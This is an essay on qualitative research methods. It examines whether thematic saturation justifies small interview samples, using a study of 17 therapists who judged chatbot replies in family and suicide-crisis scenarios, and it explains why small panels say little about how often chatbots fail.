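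Guest and colleagues draw on a theory from anthropology which holds that people who know a subject well agree about it more than novices do. By this theory, as few as four highly competent people can be enough to establish what a group knows. Four therapists, for instance, may be enough to list the questions in a standard suicide risk assessment. But the theory deals with structured questions about shared knowledge, and much of what researchers ask experts about chatbots is a matter of opinion. Even the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed about what a good reply has to contain.

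Early saturation can also be a sign of poor interviewing. If a researcher asks each therapist only whether a reply was helpful, and not why, the answers will soon repeat. Wutich and colleagues cite research in which thorough follow-up questions brought out more themes from fewer people, while superficial interviews reached saturation quickly. They call it dangerous to conclude from quick saturation that the interviews were adequate.

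### New codes until the last interview

Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) looked at larger samples in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*. They re-examined five studies for the US Food and Drug Administration in which patients or doctors had talked about medicines over video. For each study, they worked out when 90% of the codes had come up at least once and when the last code first came up.

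| Participants | Interviews | 90% of codes after | Last new code in interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with conditions treated with biologic medicines | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| Patients with diabetes or vulvovaginal atrophy | 48 | 21 | 47 |
| Doctors who prescribe often | 70 | 23 | 67 |
| Patients with type 2 diabetes | 35 | 15 | 33 |
| Patients with psoriasis | 35 | 15 | 32 |

In every study, new codes were still appearing in one of the last four interviews, but they came slowly. In the study with doctors, at most 36 of the 362 codes first appeared in the last 47 interviews, fewer than one per interview.

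The researchers had also anticipated many of the late codes. In four of the five studies, 73–82% of them were in the codebook before the analysis began. In the fifth, which combined patients with diabetes and patients with vulvovaginal atrophy, 69% of the late codes were additions to the codebook. Squire and colleagues suspect that this was because the two conditions are so different. Across all five studies, 44–64% of the late codes came up in just one interview.

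The studies with more structured interview guides reached 90% sooner. When the researchers counted only the broad codes at the top level of the codebook, reaching 90% took three or four more interviews. This doesn't fit well with Guest and colleagues' expectation that researchers who want only overarching themes will reach saturation earlier.

Squire and colleagues consider 90% of the codes a reasonable target, because later interviews add little for their cost. Wutich and colleagues cite the same study as a sign that online interviews may need samples of 30 to 67, but that range is for finding 100% of the codes, while the usual figures of nine or 12 are for about 90%. At 90%, the study's range is 15 to 23, which is still higher than in most earlier tests. The video format may not have contributed to this difference, since the studies also differed in topic, codebook and number of interviews.

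### Why a finished study always reaches 100%

All the percentages so far compare the codes found up to a given interview with the codes found in the whole study. If *C*ₖ is the number of different codes found after *k* interviews and *N* is the total number of interviews, the share is *C*ₖ / *C*_N. After the last interview, *k* equals *N*, so the share is 100% whatever the participants said and whether the study had three interviews or 300.

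In the West African study, the percentage of saturation depends on which total is used. After 12 interviews the team had 100 codes, which was 92% of the 109 codes from Ghana but 88% of the 114 codes from both countries. If the team had stopped there, the same 100 codes would have been 100%. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) mixes the two totals in its summary of the study, which gives 70% of all 114 codes after six interviews but 92% of only the Ghana codes after 12.

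A figure such as "90% after nine interviews" therefore doesn't account for codes that nobody in the study mentioned. Researchers can calculate it only after they have finished, so they can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Base size, run length and threshold

Guest, Namey and Chen designed their method to avoid this problem. Researchers compare the latest interviews with the first few, so they can do the calculation while the study is still going on. They have to choose three numbers:

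- The base size is the number of interviews at the start whose codes serve as the standard of comparison. The authors tested four, five and six.
- The run length is the number of consecutive interviews in which researchers look for new codes, usually two or three. It counts interviews and has nothing to do with runs of a chatbot.
- The threshold is the amount of new information that researchers are willing to accept as saturation. The authors suggest either 5% or nothing at all.

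Researchers divide the number of new codes in a run by the number of different codes in the base. If the result is above the threshold, they do one more interview, move the run forward by one and calculate again.

Suppose eight therapists comment on a chatbot's replies, and their interviews produce 10, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 new codes. With a base size of four, the base holds 10 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 21 codes. The calculation for a run length of two is as follows.

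| Interviews in the run | New codes | Share of the 21 base codes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 9.5% |
| 6 and 7 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4.8% |
| 7 and 8 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0% |

At a threshold of 5%, the team can stop after the seventh interview. The last two interviews only confirm that little new is coming in, so by this method the study reached saturation at interview five, written as 5⁺². At a threshold of 0%, the team needs the eighth interview too, giving 6⁺². The older calculation would have put 90% saturation at the fourth interview, since 21 of the 23 codes had appeared by then, but the team could have known this only at the end.

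Guest, Namey and Chen argue that dividing by the base evens out differences between researchers who use many narrow codes and those who use a few broad ones, but it does so only partly. With 100 codes in the base, a run can add five new ones and still meet the 5% threshold. With fewer than 20, a single new code exceeds the threshold, so 5% is equivalent to 0%.

The paper tested the method on three finished studies. It drew 10,000 random samples from each study's interviews, put them in random order, and checked when each sample met the threshold and how many of the study's codes had appeared by then. The table gives the medians for a base size of four and a run length of two.

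| Study | Interviews to reach 5% | Codes found | Interviews to reach 0% | Codes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 African American men on seeking health care | 6 | 78% | 11 | 87% |
| 48 mothers on medical risks in pregnancy | 6 | 79% | 11 | 87% |
| 60 women in Kenya and South Africa at risk of HIV | 9 | 64% | 12 | 69% |

These numbers don't include the interviews in the run. In the third study, two interviews in a row could add nothing new while about 31% of the codes were still missing. Guest, Namey and Chen attribute the slower progress in that study to its more varied participants. The random samples could include the same interview twice, and a repeat can't contain a new code, so the method may have signalled saturation somewhat too early in this test.

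Chance also plays a large part. Among the men, the middle 90% of the samples reached the 0% threshold after five to 17 interviews. The base size made almost no difference. Looking for new codes in three interviews instead of two raised the median for the 0% threshold to 14 interviews for the men and 16 for the women in Africa. It also raised the share of codes found to 90% for the men and 76% for the women.

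The authors admit that the choice of threshold is subjective and that nobody can know what five more interviews would have added. In the example with eight therapists, a ninth interview could still produce three new codes. The method's advantage is that readers can see how strict the researchers were. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* (2026), an Australian study of student placements in aged care homes, used the method for its interviews with relatives and reported the counts. The first interview produced 22 new codes and the fifth produced none.

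### Three interviews in a row with nothing new

An older rule, which Jill Francis and colleagues proposed in 2010, uses numbers of interviews instead of percentages. Researchers decide in advance how many interviews they will analyse first and how many in a row must then bring nothing new before they stop. Francis and colleagues used an initial sample of ten and a stopping criterion of three, so a study needs at least 13 interviews to pass. The study of eight therapists in the example would fail even with a smaller initial sample, because it would have only two interviews in a row without a new code.

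At a threshold of 0%, the two methods are almost the same because the denominator no longer matters. The rule of ten and three works much like a base size of ten with a run length of three. The larger initial sample makes it harder to stop early by luck. But Hennink and colleagues note that Francis and colleagues gave no reason for choosing ten. Guest, Namey and Chen object that Francis and colleagues tested only this combination and that small studies will struggle to meet the rule.

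Francis and colleagues applied the rule to two sets of interviews, one about genetic screening for relatives of people with Paget's disease and one about how doctors treat sore throats without antibiotics. They took the categories of beliefs in advance from a psychological theory and checked each category separately. The screening study reached saturation within its 17 interviews. In the study of doctors, according to Hennink and colleagues, only one category had reached saturation after 14 interviews. The later review by Hennink and Kaiser nevertheless lists that study as having reached saturation at 14. A single statement about a whole study can therefore hide that it had too few interviews for some of its topics.

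Some researchers use the three-interview criterion without the initial ten interviews. *Developing Clinical Leadership in Orthopedic Nursing* (2026), an interview study of staff in one hospital department, defined saturation as three consecutive interviews without new codes or themes. The team declared saturation after the sixth interview and did a seventh to confirm it. By that definition, all the codes must have come from the first three interviews. The team limited its claim to the department it had studied.

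## When saturation justifies a small sample

Researchers usually report saturation to show that their sample was large enough. Scholich and colleagues defend their sample of 17 therapists this way. This argument can justify a small panel for conclusions about therapists' views, but not for conclusions about how chatbots behave, because interviewing more therapists doesn't produce more chatbot replies.

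The argument depends on four premises:

- New interviews had stopped adding themes.
- The people interviewed cover the relevant range of views.
- The transcripts they read cover the relevant range of chatbot behaviour.
- The conclusion is about which themes exist, not how common they are.

### Whether the interviews had stopped adding themes

Scholich and colleagues mention saturation in only one sentence, where they discuss the limits of their study. They don't define it, and they report neither a stopping rule nor the number of new codes in each interview. Recruitment lasted a month, but readers can't tell whether it ended because the answers had begun to repeat.

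The claim may still be true. Seventeen interviews are usually enough to find most of the codes, and the therapists all read the same six transcripts, which makes answers repeat sooner. However, understanding what people mean usually takes more interviews. Most of the therapists disliked Pi's emojis, for example, but a few thought emojis could help a chatbot connect with younger users. It's hard to tell from a few remarks when emojis would help and when they would offend. The team could still check its claim by going through the interviews in order and counting the new codes in each.

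Authors rarely provide such evidence. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) examined 214 studies published in three health journals between 2003 and 2017. Only 60 (28%) gave a reason for their sample size. Of the 83 reasons given, 46 (55%) were saturation. Practical limits such as time and money came next, with eight. No author who claimed saturation supported the claim with evidence from their own study, though some cited other publications. One study's justification for treating 13 interviews as sufficient was that earlier work had recommended at least 12.

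Victoria Clarke and Virginia Braun, two psychologists who developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, did part of that earlier work. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, they complain that a study credited them with setting a minimum of 12 interviews, although the text it cited gives no such minimum. They also hear from researchers who claim saturation only because reviewers and editors insist on it. A common checklist for interview studies includes an item on whether saturation was discussed, so mentioning it can help an article get published whether or not anyone measured it.

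Vasileiou and colleagues found three studies that, like the therapist study, reported saturation or something similar and still listed their small sample as a limitation. They ask why a sample that is large enough to reach saturation should count as small. A sample can reach saturation and still be too small for other purposes. Seventeen therapists may be enough to discover the main objections to a chatbot but too few to estimate how many therapists share each one.

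Authors in other fields are no more open about their reasons for choosing a sample size. *How many interviews do I need?* covers 562 studies from six management journals. The studies used between 2 and 682 interviews, and most gave no explicit reason for the number, which had little or no relation to the method. An editor at a leading journal told the researchers that manuscripts rarely had fewer than 50 interviews. This custom doesn't show how many interviews a research question needs.

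### Which therapists took part

Interviews can also stop adding themes because the participants are too much alike. Scholich and colleagues recruited volunteers, some possibly through forwarded invitations, and paid each $75. Therapists with strong opinions for or against chatbots were probably more likely to reply.

The article describes the therapists' gender, ethnicity, age, education and years of practice, but not their approach to therapy. This matters because their main complaint was that chatbots give advice too soon. Most of them believed that therapy is "inquiry rather than advice", yet some treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, include a lot of teaching and exercises to do between sessions. Therapists who work this way might mind early suggestions less, or might object that the chatbot had suggested the wrong exercise. If the panel included few of them, the interviews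 could have reached saturation without either view coming up.

Forwarded invitations make this more likely. Sim, Saunders and colleagues point out in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?* that people recruited through their acquaintances will almost certainly raise related themes. Seventeen interviews with colleagues and friends of colleagues may therefore contain less variety than 17 interviews with strangers.

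A team can test a claim of saturation by interviewing people who are likely to disagree. Once the answers begin to repeat, it could interview a few therapists who set exercises, a few who work on crisis lines, and a few whose clients already use chatbots. If they add nothing new, the claim is much more convincing than it would be after three more interviews with people like the first 17.

### New scenarios bring new codes

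The third premise is about the transcripts. Researchers normally count new codes per interview, so when the count falls to zero, they know only that more interviews about the same material are adding little.

In the earlier example of eight therapists, the first four interviews produced 21 codes and the last two produced no new ones, so the study met even the strictest threshold. Suppose the team now shows a ninth therapist a new scenario, in which a user wants to stop taking antidepressants, and the interview produces five new codes. That is 24% of the base of 21, well above the usual threshold of 5%. The first eight interviews had reached saturation for the old scenario, but they could hardly have shown what therapists think of a chatbot's advice on medication.

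The ninth therapist might have unusual views. To find out, the team could show the new scenario to some of the first eight. If their responses also lead to new codes, the scenario is the likely reason.

The real study shows the same thing. The crisis scenario produced one of the seven themes and three of the 11 subthemes. It also reversed one of the therapists' main criticisms, that the chatbots were too directive. If the therapists had read only the family transcripts, the interviews might well still have reached saturation, and the team might have advised developers to make chatbots less directive in general.

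The choice of chatbots also limited the themes. The panel never saw replies from the three chatbots that gave the user a crisis number. Gemini gave one early and later urged the user to call in three consecutive messages. Claude recommended 911, and the Character.ai chatbot recommended a suicide hotline. Therapists who read these replies might have discussed whether an early referral feels like a rejection, whether repeating it helps, and when someone should call an ambulance instead of a hotline. The transcripts they did read contained no crisis number, so they had little reason to raise these questions.

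Sim and colleagues cite an older argument that a qualitative sample can consist of events or experiences as well as people. The claim of saturation in the therapist study covers only the sample of people, not the samples of scenarios, chatbots and transcripts.

### The chance of missing something

The formula for repeated runs of a chatbot also shows how much a small sample of people or transcripts can miss. If a feature occurs in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random, independent cases include it at least once is

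1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the two sample sizes that matter most in the therapist study.

| Sample | Feature | Chance that the sample includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 experts | A view held by 10% of experts | 83% |
| 6 transcripts | A failure in 10% of conversations | 47% |
| 6 transcripts | A failure in 1% of conversations | 6% |

Seventeen experts would probably include someone with a fairly uncommon view, but six transcripts would probably not include a fairly uncommon failure.

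Researchers can also use the formula when they find no failures. If a chatbot's failure rate is 39%, six transcripts will all be clean about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, six clean transcripts therefore rule out only failure rates above 39%. A single clean transcript, the most any chatbot could have had in the crisis scenario, rules out only rates above 95%.

These figures assume random and independent sampling, and the therapist study had neither. Volunteers may differ from other therapists. If 10% of all therapists hold a view but only 2% of those who would answer the invitation do, the chance that a sample of 17 includes it falls from 83% to 29%. Colleagues who recruit each other may think alike, and if the 17 therapists represented only nine independent points of view, the chance would be 61%. People may also hold a view without mentioning it, and if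 only half of those who hold it bring it up, the chance that the researchers hear it is 58%.

The transcripts are even less like a random sample, because the researchers chose both the scenarios and the chatbots. If a failure can happen only in a crisis, the three family transcripts can't show it. The other three would have a 27% chance of showing a failure that occurs in 10% of crises.

Researchers can also find more with a small sample if they choose it deliberately. Six random everyday conversations would almost certainly include no suicidal user, but a researcher can write a crisis scenario. Deliberate selection helps with interviews too. Sim and colleagues describe a simulation with 101 codes, in which a random person had, on average, less than a 10% chance of revealing any given code. Finding all the codes took more than 1,000 people chosen at random, but only 46 if each new person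 was sure to add at least one code, and 20 if each was the person who would add the most. Real researchers can't know in advance who will add the most, but they can make reasonable guesses. However, a sample chosen to contain failures doesn't show how common they are.

### Whether meanings can run out

Braun and Clarke have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a large and varied sample. In some forms of thematic analysis, researchers settle on a codebook early and apply it to every interview, so they can count when new codes stop appearing. In reflexive thematic analysis, the form Braun and Clarke developed, codes can be split, merged, renamed or dropped until the researcher decides to stop. Researchers build themes by interpretation, so someone who returns to the same interviews with a new idea can always find something new.

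For example, a researcher might notice that the therapists criticised the chatbots for lacking the skills that set therapists' profession apart, and interpret part of the criticism as a defence of that profession. This new theme would come from rereading the 17 interviews, and an eighteenth interview might not have helped the researcher find it.

Braun and Clarke also warn that some themes are only topics. If researchers ask everyone about a subject and then report it as a theme, it will appear from the first interview, and saturation is almost inevitable. Some of the themes in the therapist study, such as "Conversational style of chatbots", are close to being topics. "Insufficient inquiry and feedback seeking by chatbots" is different because it expresses an opinion that the therapists shared and could have rejected.

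Scholich and colleagues don't specify which form of thematic analysis they used. They revised their themes weekly, which is closer to the open form and makes it harder to know what had stopped changing when they reached saturation. But their findings mostly stay close to what the therapists said aloud. Braun and Clarke accept that a judgement of "no new" may be warranted when the questions are structured, the participants are similar, and the codes cover fairly obvious meanings. Braun and Clarke's objection therefore rules out saturation for deeper interpretations, but not for a list of complaints.

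### Choosing a number in advance

Funders and ethics committees often want to know the number of interviews before a study begins. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offer a tool that extends the formula above. Researchers choose how rare a theme they want to find, how many times they want to hear it, and what chance of success they want. To have an 80% chance of hearing a theme at least twice if 10% of people hold it, they need 29 participants. With 17, the chance is 52%. Fugard and Potts present the tool as a planning aid and don't want it to become a ritual requirement.

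But the tool drew strong criticism. Emmel (2015), in *Themes, variables, and the limits to calculating sample size in qualitative research*, objects that it treats a theme as a variable that each person either has or lacks, and assumes that researchers can know how common a theme is before they start. Braun and Clarke, in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, compare this idea of a theme to diamonds scattered in the sand, and consider a theme more like a cake, which doesn't exist until someone bakes it. They add that a theme can be common without mattering to the research question, and that one mention doesn't make a theme. They accept that the tool may have some value for analyses with a fixed codebook.

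The complaint about prior knowledge is weaker than the one about diamonds, because researchers can decide how rare a theme they want to detect without knowing which themes exist. The complaint about diamonds applies much more to people's views than to chatbots' failures. Whether a transcript contains a crisis number, for example, doesn't depend on who reads it. The formula is therefore more trustworthy for chatbot transcripts than for interviews, although researchers mostly discuss it in relation to interviews.

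Sim and colleagues are sceptical of every method for fixing the sample size in advance. Rules of thumb range from five to 35 participants for studies that build a theory from interviews. Calculations depend on a guess about how common a theme is. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of hearing a theme at least once needs 19 people if 15% of the population hold it, but 29 if only 10% do. More fundamentally, they consider it illogical to specify how many people it will take to understand something that nobody understands yet. They suggest giving funders a provisional upper limit and explaining how the team will decide when to stop. For a chatbot study, the plan could be to interview up to 30 therapists and stop after three interviews in a row without a new code.

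Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, propose replacing saturation with "information power". The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer people it needs. Researchers need fewer participants if they have a narrow aim, participants whose experience closely fits it, an established theory and good conversations, and if they analyse a few cases in depth instead of comparing many. In an invented example, a doctoral student wants to study how patients care for diabetic foot ulcers. She is shy and new to research, so she may need more interviews, but she knows the subject well and nurses will help her find suitable patients. Her supervisor completed a similar study with six interviews. Malterud and colleagues suggest ten as a cautious first estimate, which she should review during the study.

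By these criteria, the therapist study is strongest in its conversations with the therapists, who commented in detail on specific replies as they read them. All were licensed professionals, but the team took whoever volunteered, and Malterud and colleagues warn that convenience samples usually need more people. The aim was broad, from the tone of single replies to the future of chatbots in mental health care, and the analysis compared all the participants. Seventeen therapists therefore seem adequate for studying reactions to the transcripts, but few for questions on which they could mostly only speculate, such as how years of chatbot use affect people.

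Sim and colleagues object that the five factors affect one another and don't work the same way in every kind of study. The first objection is a little unfair, because Malterud and colleagues describe the factors as related and don't intend them as a checklist for calculating a number. But two researchers could weigh the factors differently and choose very different sample sizes. The approach is still better than a bare claim of saturation, because readers can see the reasons and disagree with them.

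### Claims that a modest sample can support

The fourth premise limits the conclusion to which themes exist. Scholich and colleagues mostly stay within this limit in reporting the interviews, but they also write that half the therapists disliked the label "social anxiety". Even if the 17 therapists were a random sample, the share among all therapists could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. Saturation doesn't narrow this range, because it concerns whether new themes are still appearing, not how many people hold each one.

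A small panel is enough when researchers want to know what a defined group thinks of defined material, and when missing a rare view would do little harm. The material has to include the situations the conclusion covers. Researchers should look for people who might disagree and report how they judged saturation, ideally with the number of new codes in each interview. They will usually need more interviews to claim they fully understand the experts' reasons than to list the experts' objections.

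The claim that therapists object when chatbots give advice too early passes this test, though it has to exclude emergencies, in which the same therapists wanted the chatbots to be more direct. All 17 therapists remarked on how much advice the chatbots gave, most thought the chatbots asked too few questions, and several explained why this could harm a client. The objection came up with all three chatbots. The claim would hold even if the team had never reached saturation, because hearing an objection is enough to show that it exists. Saturation matters for the further claim that more therapists would have raised no other important objections, and the missing evidence weakens that claim.

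Saturation cannot support a claim about how often chatbots mishandle crises. Four of the seven chatbots (57%) that Scholich and colleagues tested gave no specific phone number. Even if the seven were a random sample of chatbots, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 90%. But the researchers chose them for their popularity and tested each on one version of one crisis. To estimate a failure rate, researchers need many runs of many different crises, and adding a hundred therapists would not substitute for those runs.

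A small sample even more clearly fails to support the claim that a chatbot is safe. Suppose all 17 therapists had approved of all six transcripts, and the last ten interviews had brought up nothing new. There would be no reasonable doubt about what the panel thought of those transcripts, but the chatbots could still fail in more than a third of conversations. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, researchers would need 299 transcripts with no failures, drawn at random from the kind of conversations they want to call safe.
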